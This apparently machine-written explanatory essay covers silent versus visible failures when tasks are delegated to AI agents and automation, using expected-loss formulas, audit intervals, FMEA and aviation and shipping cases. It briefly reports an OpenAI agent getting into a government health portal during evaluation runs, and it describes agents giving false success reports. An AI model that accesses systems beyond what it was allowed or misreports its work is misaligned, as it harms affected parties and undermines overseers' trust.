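# Failure visibility and the delegation of tasks between humans and automated systems

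## Visible and silent failures, and why the difference matters for delegation

Delegation means handing a task, with the authority to act, to another person or to an automated system. People have long delegated work to machines such as autopilots and payroll software, and they now also delegate it to AI agents, which can buy things, send messages and change records on a person's behalf. Engineers call the division of a job's tasks between people and machines "function allocation". All of these systems sometimes fail, and the harm depends on how often they fail, whether anyone notices in time, and whether anyone can still undo the action.

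Suppose that in early March a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight for 9/4, meaning 9 April, and supplies a payment card. If the bank declines the card, the airline's system returns an error, the agent reports that the payment did not go through, and the traveller tries another card. If the card works but the agent reads 9/4 in the American order, it buys a ticket for 4 September and reports that the flight is booked, so the traveller has no reason to look further.

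The declined card is a visible failure, one that is apparent to someone who can act on it. Error messages, crashes and refusals are also visible failures. The wrong date is a silent failure, which gives no sign at the time, so the result looks like a success. It is also a false success, because the agent says it completed a task that it did not complete. An agent that reports its own failure produces an honest failure. The terms "false success" and "honest failure" come from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), an analysis of customer-service agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, an older engineering paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, instead divides failures into signaled and unsignaled ones, and reserves "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all.

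### How an agent turns text into a booking

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as run code, query databases or send messages. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, runs the tool specified in that text and returns the result to the model, as Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains. The harness can also check or block the model's tool calls.

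A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the tool is a booking function, and the inputs are a date, two airports and a card number. The harness sends the request to the airline through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from others, and of replies it can return. The reply goes back to the model, which writes another tool call or a message to the traveller.

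In the booking with the declined card, the model receives an error and only has to pass it on. In the other, the request for a seat on 4 September is valid, so the airline's API sells the seat and returns a confirmation. Monitoring software has nothing to detect because the booking produces no exception, error code or unusual delay. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes silent failures as lacking these signals.

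AI agents also depend heavily on explicit error signals. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and injected a single fault into the tools partway through. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others made the tool return a believable wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials, partly because the test environments produce genuine errors, so 58.8% overstates how often they caught the planted fault. None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026, and the rates may have changed since, so the gap between the two kinds of fault is more useful than the rates themselves.

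### Visibility depends on the observer

Whether a failure is visible or silent depends on who is looking. The airline's database and the harness's log both contain the date 4 September from the moment of purchase. An engineer at the travel company could find the error there if they had a reason to look and some way of knowing which date the traveller meant. The log does not make the failure any more visible to the traveller.

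The same problem appeared in cloud computing before it appeared in AI agents. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents in Microsoft's Azure service in which virtual machines lost their outside network connection. The failure-detection software relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running, which still arrived by an internal route. It therefore classed the machines as healthy, and no repair began until a user complained. Huang and colleagues call this differential observability, meaning that one party is affected by a failure that the party responsible for repair does not detect. The reverse case, in which the monitor detects trouble before users notice it, is harmless or even helpful, because repair can start early.

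AI agents also present a less benign reverse case, in which the operator knows about the failure and the injured party does not. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on press reports and company statements, reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and someone there read the email the next day.

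In this case, the detection delay (the time between a failure and its discovery) was about two months for OpenAI and 85 days for the agency. For nearly four weeks, the failure was visible to OpenAI but silent to the agency whose systems it affected. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before disclosing the failure, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Australia's prime minister said the disclosure took "way too long".

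Any statistic on hidden failures should therefore specify who the failures were hidden from. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. That 79% is the share a company would miss if it only watched for complaints. It doesn't measure how many failures users missed, because the most common pattern was the user abruptly leaving, and some of those people presumably left because they had noticed the failure. The share also falls to 50% in conversations where the user wrote more than once. Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found far fewer failures. Most were still invisible, but this is weak evidence because the conversations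 ended with the model's first answer, so the user had no chance to object.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Noticing a failure helps most when someone can still repair it. A reversible action is one whose earlier state someone can restore. *Revisable by Design* puts this in symbols, in a form common to planning theory and databases:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

An action is reversible if an inverse action can return the world to its earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action, such as a refund, can offset its effect. An irreversible action can be neither reversed nor compensated for. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensation is possible only at a prohibitive cost. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives an example of each type: clearing a draft text field is reversible, a mistaken notification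 can be compensated for by sending a cancellation, and deleting an account's archives is irreversible.

Restoring an earlier state exactly is harder than an "undo" button makes it seem. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements in *Can You Undo It?*: a full record of the earlier state, an actor who can write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the change. Strictly applied, the third requirement rules out nearly every purchase, because a seller has acted on it. But a free cancellation that returns the whole fare is close enough to count as restoration for the traveller.

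The classification schemes disagree more seriously about messages. *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification as compensable, while Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications among irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their most restrictive class, even when the sender can delete the stored copy. The disagreement is about whether the effect is the message itself or what its reader now knows. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but does very little about a leaked diagnosis.

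These labels are still unsettled judgments. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the pair's own draft list and 67 were stricter.

### The four combinations

Visibility and reversibility vary independently, which gives four kinds of case.

| | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible failure** | An agent puts a dentist's appointment on top of a meeting in a private calendar, and the calendar flags the clash. | An agent emails a salary list to the wrong colleague, who writes back within a minute. |
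| **Silent failure** | A mail filter moves a job offer to the spam folder, which the mail service empties after 30 days. | An agent clearing disk space permanently deletes "duplicate" photographs that were the only copies. |

The calendar clash takes up a moment of its owner's time. Nobody can unsend the salary list, but because the reply came quickly, the sender can ask the colleague to delete the file, warn the people on it and stop the agent before it sends anything else. The owner of the photographs has no such chance and may not discover the loss until years later. Many visible failures do even less harm because they stop the action before it takes effect, as when the card was declined and there was nothing to undo.

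A failure's visibility and reversibility don't show how much is at stake. Losing an old shopping list silently and permanently harms nobody, while a visible, reversible error in a hospital can hurt a patient before anyone reverses it. Partnership on AI therefore treats an action's stakes and its reversibility as separate factors when judging how much failure detection an agent needs.

The job offer in the spam folder is the case people most easily misjudge. It looks safe because moving an email back takes one click, but that only works for 30 days, after which the email is deleted.

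### Detection delay against the recovery window

The recovery window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo its effects at acceptable cost. Write *D* for the detection delay, *r* for the time that the repair itself takes and *W* for the recovery window. Recovery works only if

*D* + *r* < *W*

When the repair is quick, this reduces to *D* < *W*. A reversible action is safe only if the detection delay is shorter than the recovery window. Otherwise, by the time anyone detects the failure, it is too late to undo the action.

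eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, a section of US federal regulations, requires airlines to let customers cancel without penalty, or hold a fare without paying, for at least 24 hours after a reservation made a week or more before departure. Suppose the agent bought the September ticket at ten on a Monday morning, from an airline that offers free cancellation. If the traveller notices the wrong month in the confirmation that evening, *D* is about eight hours and the traveller can recover the whole fare. If the traveller finds out at the airport on 9 April, *D* is around five weeks and the recovery window closed on the Tuesday after the purchase. The purchase is then at best compensable, perhaps by changing the ticket for a fee. The traveller also misses whatever they were flying to, which no airline can reverse.

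A traveller's chance to back out for free also depends on details that an agent may settle without mentioning them. The federal rule doesn't cover flights that leave within a week of booking, and, as the travel site Daily Passport points out, it works differently for tickets bought from travel agencies. An airline can also satisfy the rule by offering the free hold instead of free cancellation, so an agent that pays at once may give up the traveller's only chance to back out without a penalty.

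Some windows for undoing an error have no fixed deadline and narrow as other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text exactly but erased the second writer's work. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. The undo technically succeeded in both cases, but the longer an error goes undetected, the more of other people's work an undo can erase.

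### From doing the task to supervising it

A traveller who books their own trip sees the date on the calendar, beside the price and again on the payment page, and so catches a mistake while booking. If the same traveller delegates the booking, they see only one sentence from the agent, and checking for mistakes becomes a separate task that someone has to decide to do.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists two properties of a task that bear on this job: verifiability, meaning how much effort and expense it takes to check the result, and reversibility. Drafting an email, which can be undone, needs less control than sending one. The paper also distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Event-triggered monitoring suits visible failures, but a silent failure triggers no event, so a supervisor who waits for an alarm will miss the recovery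 window. Periodic checks can work if the gap between them is shorter than the recovery window by enough time to make the repair. A daily check of the bookings is slightly too slow for a 24-hour cancellation rule, because it may leave no time to cancel.

Practice seems to be moving from step-by-step approval towards intervention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work for long periods without approving each step but interrupt it more often. That may be a sensible use of attention, but something has to prompt an interruption, and a silent failure does not. The difficulty grows when people monitor a system less than its failures warrant (automation complacency) or follow its output over other evidence even when the output is wrong (automation bias).

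Programming is also unusually forgiving to supervise this way, because the programming environment does much of the checking. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents overlooked their own error in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, since a failing test or an error message exposed what they had missed. A booking agent has no such test unless someone builds one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends judging a flight-booking agent by whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent says. That check would not catch the problem with the September ticket, because a reservation does exist.

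The check needs an invariant, a property that must hold if the system worked correctly, so that a violation proves an error. Here the invariant is that the date on the ticket matches the date the traveller meant. If the harness takes the intended date from the agent's reading of 9/4, the dates will match and the check will pass even if the agent misread it. The intended date therefore has to come from the traveller, perhaps through a message that spells out "4 September" and asks for confirmation before the agent pays.

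## The expected cost of unnoticed failures

Comparing the detection delay with the recovery window shows whether a single failure can be repaired, but deciding whether to delegate a whole class of tasks requires an average over many tasks. Let *p* be the failure rate, *c* the cost of a failure that someone catches in time, and *m* the cost of one that no one notices. Let *D* now be the chance of timely detection, meaning that the detection delay plus the repair time is shorter than the recovery window.

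A task fails and someone catches the failure with probability *p* × *D*, at a cost of *c*. It fails and nobody catches the failure in time with probability *p* × (1 − *D*), at a cost of *m*. Adding the two gives

expected loss per task = *p* × [*D* × *c* + (1 − *D*) × *m*]

Suppose a caught booking error costs $20 of somebody's time and a missed one costs $5,000 in new tickets and lost business. Agent A fails on 5% of tasks, but people catch 98% of those failures in time because most are declined cards and error messages. Agent B fails on only 1% of tasks, but people catch only 10% of those failures.

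| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 10 |
| Caught in time | 49 | 1 |
| Missed | 1 | 9 |
| Expected loss per task | $5.98 | $45.02 |

Agent B fails a fifth as often as Agent A, but its expected loss is about seven and a half times as large. Because *m* is much larger than *c*, the loss depends almost entirely on the number of missed failures. Agent B would need a *D* of about 88% to match Agent A's loss without failing less often. If *D* stayed at 10%, Agent B would have to fail on only one task in 750.

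The formula also helps in deciding whether to improve accuracy or detection. Raising Agent A's detection from 98% to 99% saves $2.49 a task, the same as cutting its failure rate from 5% to 2.9%. For Agent B, halving the failure rate saves as much as raising detection from 10% to 55%, so the cheaper of the two is the better investment.

The formula omits the cost of checking. Without that cost, Agent A is $39 a task cheaper than Agent B, so if Agent A's better detection costs more than $39 a task, Agent B is cheaper overall. False alarms also add to the cost. If a check flags a quarter of the sound tasks, and each costs $20 to clear, Agent A's cost rises by $4.75 a task.

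Using a single *D* for all failures can also understate the loss, because the expensive failures may be harder to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, who considered the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice. Suppose that half of an agent's failures would cost $1,000 each if missed and people catch 99% of them, while the other half would cost $9,000 each and people catch 81%. Using the averages, $5,000 and 90%, gives an expected loss of $500 per failure, but calculating the two halves separately gives $860. However, the survey recorded opinions and did not measure detection. Users who had never encountered a kind of failure also rated it less noticeable than those who had, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern.

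### How often someone looks

Many silent failures are discovered only when somebody checks, so *D* depends on the interval between checks. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective devices, has a standard formula for this. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank with a separate level sensor and shutdown valve to prevent overfilling. On most days the valve isn't needed, so if it jams open, the fault stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the tank overfills. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

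Let λ be the rate of such failures and τ the interval between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. It then climbs in nearly a straight line, reaching about λτ just before the next test, provided that λτ is small. The average over the interval is half the final value:

average chance that the device is secretly out of order ≈ λ × τ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand give an example of a device that has two such failures per million hours and is tested once a year. Its average chance of being out of order is about 0.9% by the formula, and testing every six months would halve that. If the tank would otherwise overfill once every ten years, the valve will fail to stop it about once in 1,100 years. The annual test would find a fault in any one device only about once in 56 years, so a long run of tests that find no fault is normal and is not a reason to stop testing.

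The formula assumes a constant failure rate, quick repairs and tests that find every fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator (HSE), also limits the formula to devices that the plant needs at most once a year and at most twice per test interval.

The assumption that the test is perfect matters most for AI agents. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, separate the faults that a test can find from those that stay hidden until the next full overhaul. If the annual test finds 90% of faults and the overhaul comes every ten years, the device in the example is out of order 1.7% of the time. The 10% of faults that the test cannot find cause more than half of that downtime. Comparing a ticket with the agent's own reading of 9/4 is also an imperfect test. If the agent misread the date, running the test every hour would not expose the error any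 sooner.

If an agent makes one silent error a day, λτ/2 is no longer a probability, but it still gives the average number of undiscovered errors. With a weekly audit, each error goes undiscovered for an average of three and a half days, and an average of three and a half errors are undiscovered at any time. A daily audit reduces these figures to half a day and half an error, but the agent still makes 365 errors a year.

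The value of the shorter wait depends on the recovery window. If the audit finds every error, the window is 24 hours and a repair takes two hours, an error is recoverable only if the agent made it no more than 22 hours before an audit. The last column uses the same $20 and $5,000 as before.

| Audit | Average wait | Caught in time | Expected loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 13% | $4,348 |
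| Daily | 12 hours | 92% | $435 |
| Twice a day | 6 hours | 100% | $20 |

A second daily audit only halves the wait before an error is found, but it removes 95% of the remaining loss, because every error is then found while it can still be corrected. If a job offer lands in a spam folder that empties after 30 days, a weekly check will find it before it is deleted, so checking daily recovers nothing more.

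### Scoring failures without exact figures

Engineers often have no reliable numbers for *p*, *D* and *m*, so they use scores instead. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, as described in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), a team lists what a system should do, each way it could fail (the failure modes), and the causes and effects of each failure. For the travel agent, a failure mode might be booking a ticket for the wrong date. The cause might be an ambiguous date format, and the effect might be a missed event.

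The team then scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect, so the score falls as *D* rises. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The product resembles *p* × (1 − *D*) × *m*, the part of the expected loss that comes from missed failures.

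Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. An article in Quality Digest points out that ranks guarantee only an order, while even addition requires equal steps between numbers. Multiplication also requires a true zero. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces a scoring table from the car industry with very unequal steps. An occurrence score of 10 stands for a failure rate of about 10%, and a score of 5 for about 0.05%. Going from 5 to 10 therefore doubles the risk priority number while the failure rate rises about 200-fold.

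This can put failures in the wrong order. Of two equally severe defects in that table, one has an occurrence score of 10 and a detection score of 4, for an automatic check that locks away faulty parts. The other has an occurrence score of 5 and a detection score of 9, for random audits. Multiplying the two scores gives 40 for the first defect and 45 for the second, so the second takes priority. But if the automatic check misses 1% of defects and the audits miss 90%, the first defect slips through on 0.1% of parts and the second on only 0.045%, so the team would be working on the less common problem.

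In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations replaced the product of the scores with a lookup table that assigns each combination an "action priority" of high, medium or low (AIAG, 2019). SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard.

The change can reverse which of two failures gets higher priority. *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making* (Komatina, Marinković and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a factory that sews leather car interiors. Needle damage scored 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection, a product of 144, and received high priority. Incorrect thread tension scored 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection. Its product was higher, at 210, but it received only medium priority because the table puts severity first.

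The table may suit silent failures less well. In the same factory, skipped stitches scored 8, 6 and 5 for severity, occurrence and detection, while puckered fabric scored 8, 5 and 6. Both products are 240, but the more frequent fault received high priority and the harder one to detect received medium. The expected-loss formula does not generally justify that preference. The product is also still used in practice, because three priority levels can't put sixteen faults in order. Komatina and colleagues returned to the risk priority number as one of four criteria for deciding which to fix first.

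Versions for AI systems consider different factors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses severity, probability and exposure to rank failures that monitoring has already flagged. This helps an overloaded reviewer, but the ranking omits failures that the monitors miss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) instead links each failure mode to its causes, observable signals and controls. This is more useful for finding silent failures, because they are the failure modes for which a team cannot name a signal.

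### When the person delegating decides how much to check

In office work, detection often depends on how carefully an employee reads what the AI produced, and careful reading takes effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice. A worker delegates a task with probability *d* and puts effort *s*, between 0 and 1, into checking the result. The worker succeeds alone with probability *p_w*, the AI with probability *p_a*, and checking catches an AI error with probability φ(*s*). The worker redoes any task in which they catch an error. The chance of success is then

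(1 − *d*)*p_w* + *d* *p_a* + *d*(1 − *p_a*)φ(*s*)*p_w*

The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand and the second covers tasks the AI gets right. The third covers tasks the AI gets wrong, where the worker notices and then succeeds. The cost has a matching structure:

(1 − *d*)*C_w* + *d*[*C_a* + *C_v*(*s*) + (1 − *p_a*)φ(*s*)*C_w*]

*C_w* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *C_a* is the cost of running the AI, and *C_v*(*s*) is the cost of checking. The last term is the cost of redoing tasks where the worker caught an error.

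In the main example, *p_w* is 0.75 and *p_a* is 0.65. Full delegation without checking lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. With checking, the rate becomes 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75 × φ, which exceeds 0.75 only if φ is above 0.10 / 0.2625, or about 38%. A perfect checker (φ = 1) would raise the rate to 91%, because the worker would retry every task the AI failed.

#### Why a sensible choice can harm the employer

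The worker and the employer value the result differently. In the example, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker's effort subtracts points from the worker's total, and 30% as many from the employer's. The AI costs nothing to run.

Suppose a worker needs 2.5 points of effort to do the task by hand and is too poor at checking the AI's work for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points from this but saves 2.5 points of effort, a net gain of 1.1. The employer loses 2.6 points from the extra failures and recovers only 0.75 from the saved effort, a net loss of 1.85. The worker has judged the AI's accuracy correctly and has no bias in its favour, so better information about the AI would not change the decision.

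A worker who was much better at checking would choose to check. By the same calculation, a worker at the top of the example's skill range would catch 58% of AI errors and raise the success rate to 80%. The worker would gain about 2.0 points and the employer about 1.7.

#### Why the choice jumps

For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight line in *d*, the share of work delegated, so it is highest when the worker delegates everything or nothing. A tiny change in skill can switch the worker from one to the other. A worker who cannot check at all gains *C_w* − 1.4 from delegating, where *C_w* is the number of points lost by doing the task by hand. This worker delegates everything if *C_w* is 1.45 but nothing if it is 1.35, and the success rate is ten percentage points higher in the second case.

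The move from manual work to checked delegation is equally abrupt. Suppose doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 1 point. Unchecked delegation would leave this worker 0.4 points worse off, so checking must make up that loss for delegation to be worthwhile. Huang and colleagues measure checking skill with a parameter α. At α = 0.35, checking falls just short, and the worker does everything by hand. At α = 0.36, checking becomes worthwhile, and checking effort jumps from zero to 0.76. But the worker catches only 35% of errors, below the 38% needed to match the success rate of manual work. The slightly better checking skill therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 74.3% and leaves the employer a little worse off.

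The change from unchecked to checked delegation is less abrupt than the others, with checking effort rising gradually from zero as skill improves. It becomes a jump if a brief check finds almost nothing or if starting to check takes a lot of effort. Adding a penalty that rises steeply with the share of work delegated makes the other jumps more gradual too, because some workers then delegate only part of their work.

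A better AI can also trigger a harmful jump. If *p_a* rises from 0.65 to 0.70, a worker who cannot check and whose manual cost is 1 point now gains 0.3 by delegating. The worker stops doing the task by hand, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. One remedy in the model is to pay for checking itself, which requires an employer who can observe whether the worker checks.

Evidence that real workers behave this way is thin. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as a success only when it matched experts on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases and the AI on 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician succeeded on 39.5%. These figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of AI errors, below the roughly 28% needed for delegation to break even. The fit illustrates how to use the model but does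 little to test it. The gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single X-ray, and the fit excluded cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI reading, because the model does not account for them.

### What the formulas leave out

#### Errors that share a cause

Multiplying probabilities is safe only when the failures are independent. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a protective system with three identical components, at least two of which must work. If each component has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested once a year, the system would be out of order about 0.008% of the time if failures were independent. If 10% of failures affect all three components at once, this rises to 0.05%, and shared causes account for about 87% of that downtime.

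A second AI model that checks the first has the same weakness. If each misses one error in ten and their misses are independent, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But if both read 9/4 in the American order, the second adds no protection against that error. Similarly, an X-ray that the AI misreads may also be hard for the clinician. The break-even calculation assumes that a worker who catches an error succeeds as often as on any other task. If the worker succeeded on 50% of those tasks instead of 75%, checking would have to catch 57% of errors, up from 38%, for delegation to break even.

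When failures share a cause, losses also come together. Of two agents with a 1% failure rate, one might get about ten of every 1,000 bookings wrong, while the other might have a 1% chance of a fault that ruins all 1,000. The expected loss per task is the same if failures are equally likely to be detected, but only the second agent could bankrupt a small travel company with a single fault.

#### Later work built on an error

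The loss formula treats *m* as fixed, and Huang and colleagues model a single task with no later consequences. In practice, a traveller with a September ticket may then book a September hotel and tell clients about the trip. If the cost of correcting an error doubles each day, moving from weekly to daily audits cuts the average cost about eighteen-fold but the average delay only seven-fold. A formula based on average delay therefore undervalues early detection when other work depends on the result.

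#### Unknown detection rates

*D* is the hardest number to obtain, because missed failures are not recorded. After 1,000 tasks, Agent A's manager has a list of 49 failures and Agent B's manager has a list of one. Anyone comparing only the lists would choose Agent B. An agent that failed on 49% of tasks and had 10% of its failures caught would produce the same list as Agent A, but would lose about $2,200 a task.

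Asking users does not solve this. Mittal and colleagues found that people's unprompted recollections did not reliably reflect how often agents failed. *D* also changes as an engineer improves *p*, because people tend to catch a smaller share of failures as they become rarer.

A manager can estimate the rate of missed failures by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of finished tasks, using information that did not come from the agent. The sample has to be large. If 300 rechecked tasks contain no missed failures, the manager can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But if each missed failure costs $5,000, a 1% rate would mean an average loss of $50 a task, which is more than Agent B's. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than Agent A's, one in 1,000, the manager would have to recheck about 3,000 tasks and find no missed failures.

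## How machines hide their own faults

The chance of catching a failure in time depends partly on the machine's design. Automation without AI can hide a fault by compensating for it, continuing to use old or degraded data, or returning a wrong value that looks right.

### Compensating until the limit

An autopilot is a feedback controller that compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and moves the controls to remove the difference. While a fault is small, the autopilot cancels its effect and the flight looks normal. As the fault grows, the autopilot corrects more, until it has used the full range of correction available to it, which engineers call its authority. The crew then has to deal with the whole problem at once.

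*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how an autopilot hid an engine fault on a China Airlines 747 in 1985. The outer right engine slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot counteracted the turn until it reached its limit. Because the aircraft had stayed steady, nobody knew there was a fault until most of the time for recovery had passed, and the crew had too little left to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

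Another of Norman's cases ended better. In a 1987 report to a NASA safety database, the captain of a three-engined airliner described cruising at 35,000 feet with all three engines drawing fuel from tank 2. The second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was also falling, and the captain sent the officer to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. It was leaking fuel and was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating without alerting the crew.

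Norman also describes a case that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft approached an airport on Cape Cod too low and too fast. The first officer called out the deviations, but the captain did not reply. This was not unusual, since he rarely replied and often flew low. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, who did not take over. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack. The aircraft crashed, seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches, and in a quarter of those approaches the aircraft hit the ground.

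Norman then proposes two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the other, to a first officer who flies by hand. For the captain, the flying is automated either way. If an engine loses power or fuel leaks from a wing, the autopilot compensates, and the crew notices the problem only by chance. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more. Norman concludes that the problem is missing feedback, not automation itself. Designers leave the feedback out because the device works without it. The resulting machine can take over the task, but it can't handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would.

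The Cape Cod crash supports the claim that the problem can occur without automation, but it also weakens the second thought experiment, because a human pilot can be as uninformative as an autopilot. The first officer imagined in that experiment helps only by speaking up. Norman was planning a formal experiment on the two situations but had no results to report.

### Carrying on with old data

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the accident to the GPS antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed.

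These estimates did not correct for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west-southwest. On the night of 10 June, more than 33 hours after the cable separated, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small characters, and marking its data as invalid. But it stood in the chart room, away from the main console, and the installer had never connected its external alarm switch. The autopilot ignored the invalid mark because its manufacturer had not programmed it to check for one. The manufacturer expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or stop transmitting, but this receiver kept sending plausible positions labeled as GPS.

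As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions drifted off course together and stayed nearly identical, so the alarm never sounded.

The officers' hourly chart plots had the same flaw, because they took the coordinates from the GPS. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that no one had done so deliberately enough to verify the position. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have been, which seemed to confirm the GPS position, but it was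 probably a different buoy, 15 miles away.

An automatic log also held evidence of the fault. It took the ship's speed from the GPS, and from 13:12 on the first day it recorded 12.7 knots at every reading, even while the ship was stuck on the shoal.

The NTSB called this a single-point, "silent" failure mode and concluded that a failure mode and effects analysis would probably have exposed the weaknesses. That seems right, provided the analysis covered the equipment as installed, because the receiver and the autopilot each had a defensible design and the fault lay in what each manufacturer assumed about the other's product.

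### Fail-stop, fail-silent and Byzantine failure

The autopilot's manufacturer had in effect assumed that a failed receiver would stop producing output. Computer engineers call a component "fail-silent" if it delivers either correct output or none. Despite the name, this is the opposite of a silent failure, which goes unnoticed, because anyone waiting for the output can notice that it is missing.

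*Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) defines a fail-stop processor by three properties: it halts before an error becomes visible to other processors, the others can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another processor can take over the work. A component with a Byzantine failure, by contrast, may do anything, including sending different values to different recipients.

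| Term | What the component does | What others can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Halts before a wrong result gets out | That it has halted |
| Fail-silent | Delivers correct output or none | Missing output, if they expect any |
| Byzantine failure | Behaves arbitrarily | Anything from a crash to no sign at all |
| Silent failure | Delivers a result that looks like a success | Nothing at the time |

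The condition in the fail-silent row matters for safety devices such as the overfill valve on a storage tank. These devices normally produce no output, so a fail-silent one gives no sign that it has failed.

Schneider observed that most real processors are "not even good approximations" of fail-stop ones, and worked out how to build an approximation from ordinary parts. To tolerate *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program, and 2*k* + 1 processors hold copies of the protected storage. The storage processors compare the write requests they receive. If the requests differ, they reject the write and halt the program. Tolerating one failure therefore takes two processors for the program and three for the storage, though several programs can share the storage processors. This turns a wrong value into a visible stop, but only for up to *k* failures, because enough simultaneous faults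 could disable any finite set of checks.

### Wrong values in a valid form

Much of the software in data centres still assumes that a faulty processor will crash or hang. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that this assumption no longer holds. Some chips have defects that the manufacturer's tests miss, and these chips occasionally miscalculate. Engineers call the error silent data corruption if the program finishes normally but its result is wrong.

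Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how a processor fault left rows missing from a database in an application that compressed and decompressed stored files. According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, a simple calculation had returned 0. Because 0 is a valid number, the software kept running and data were lost.

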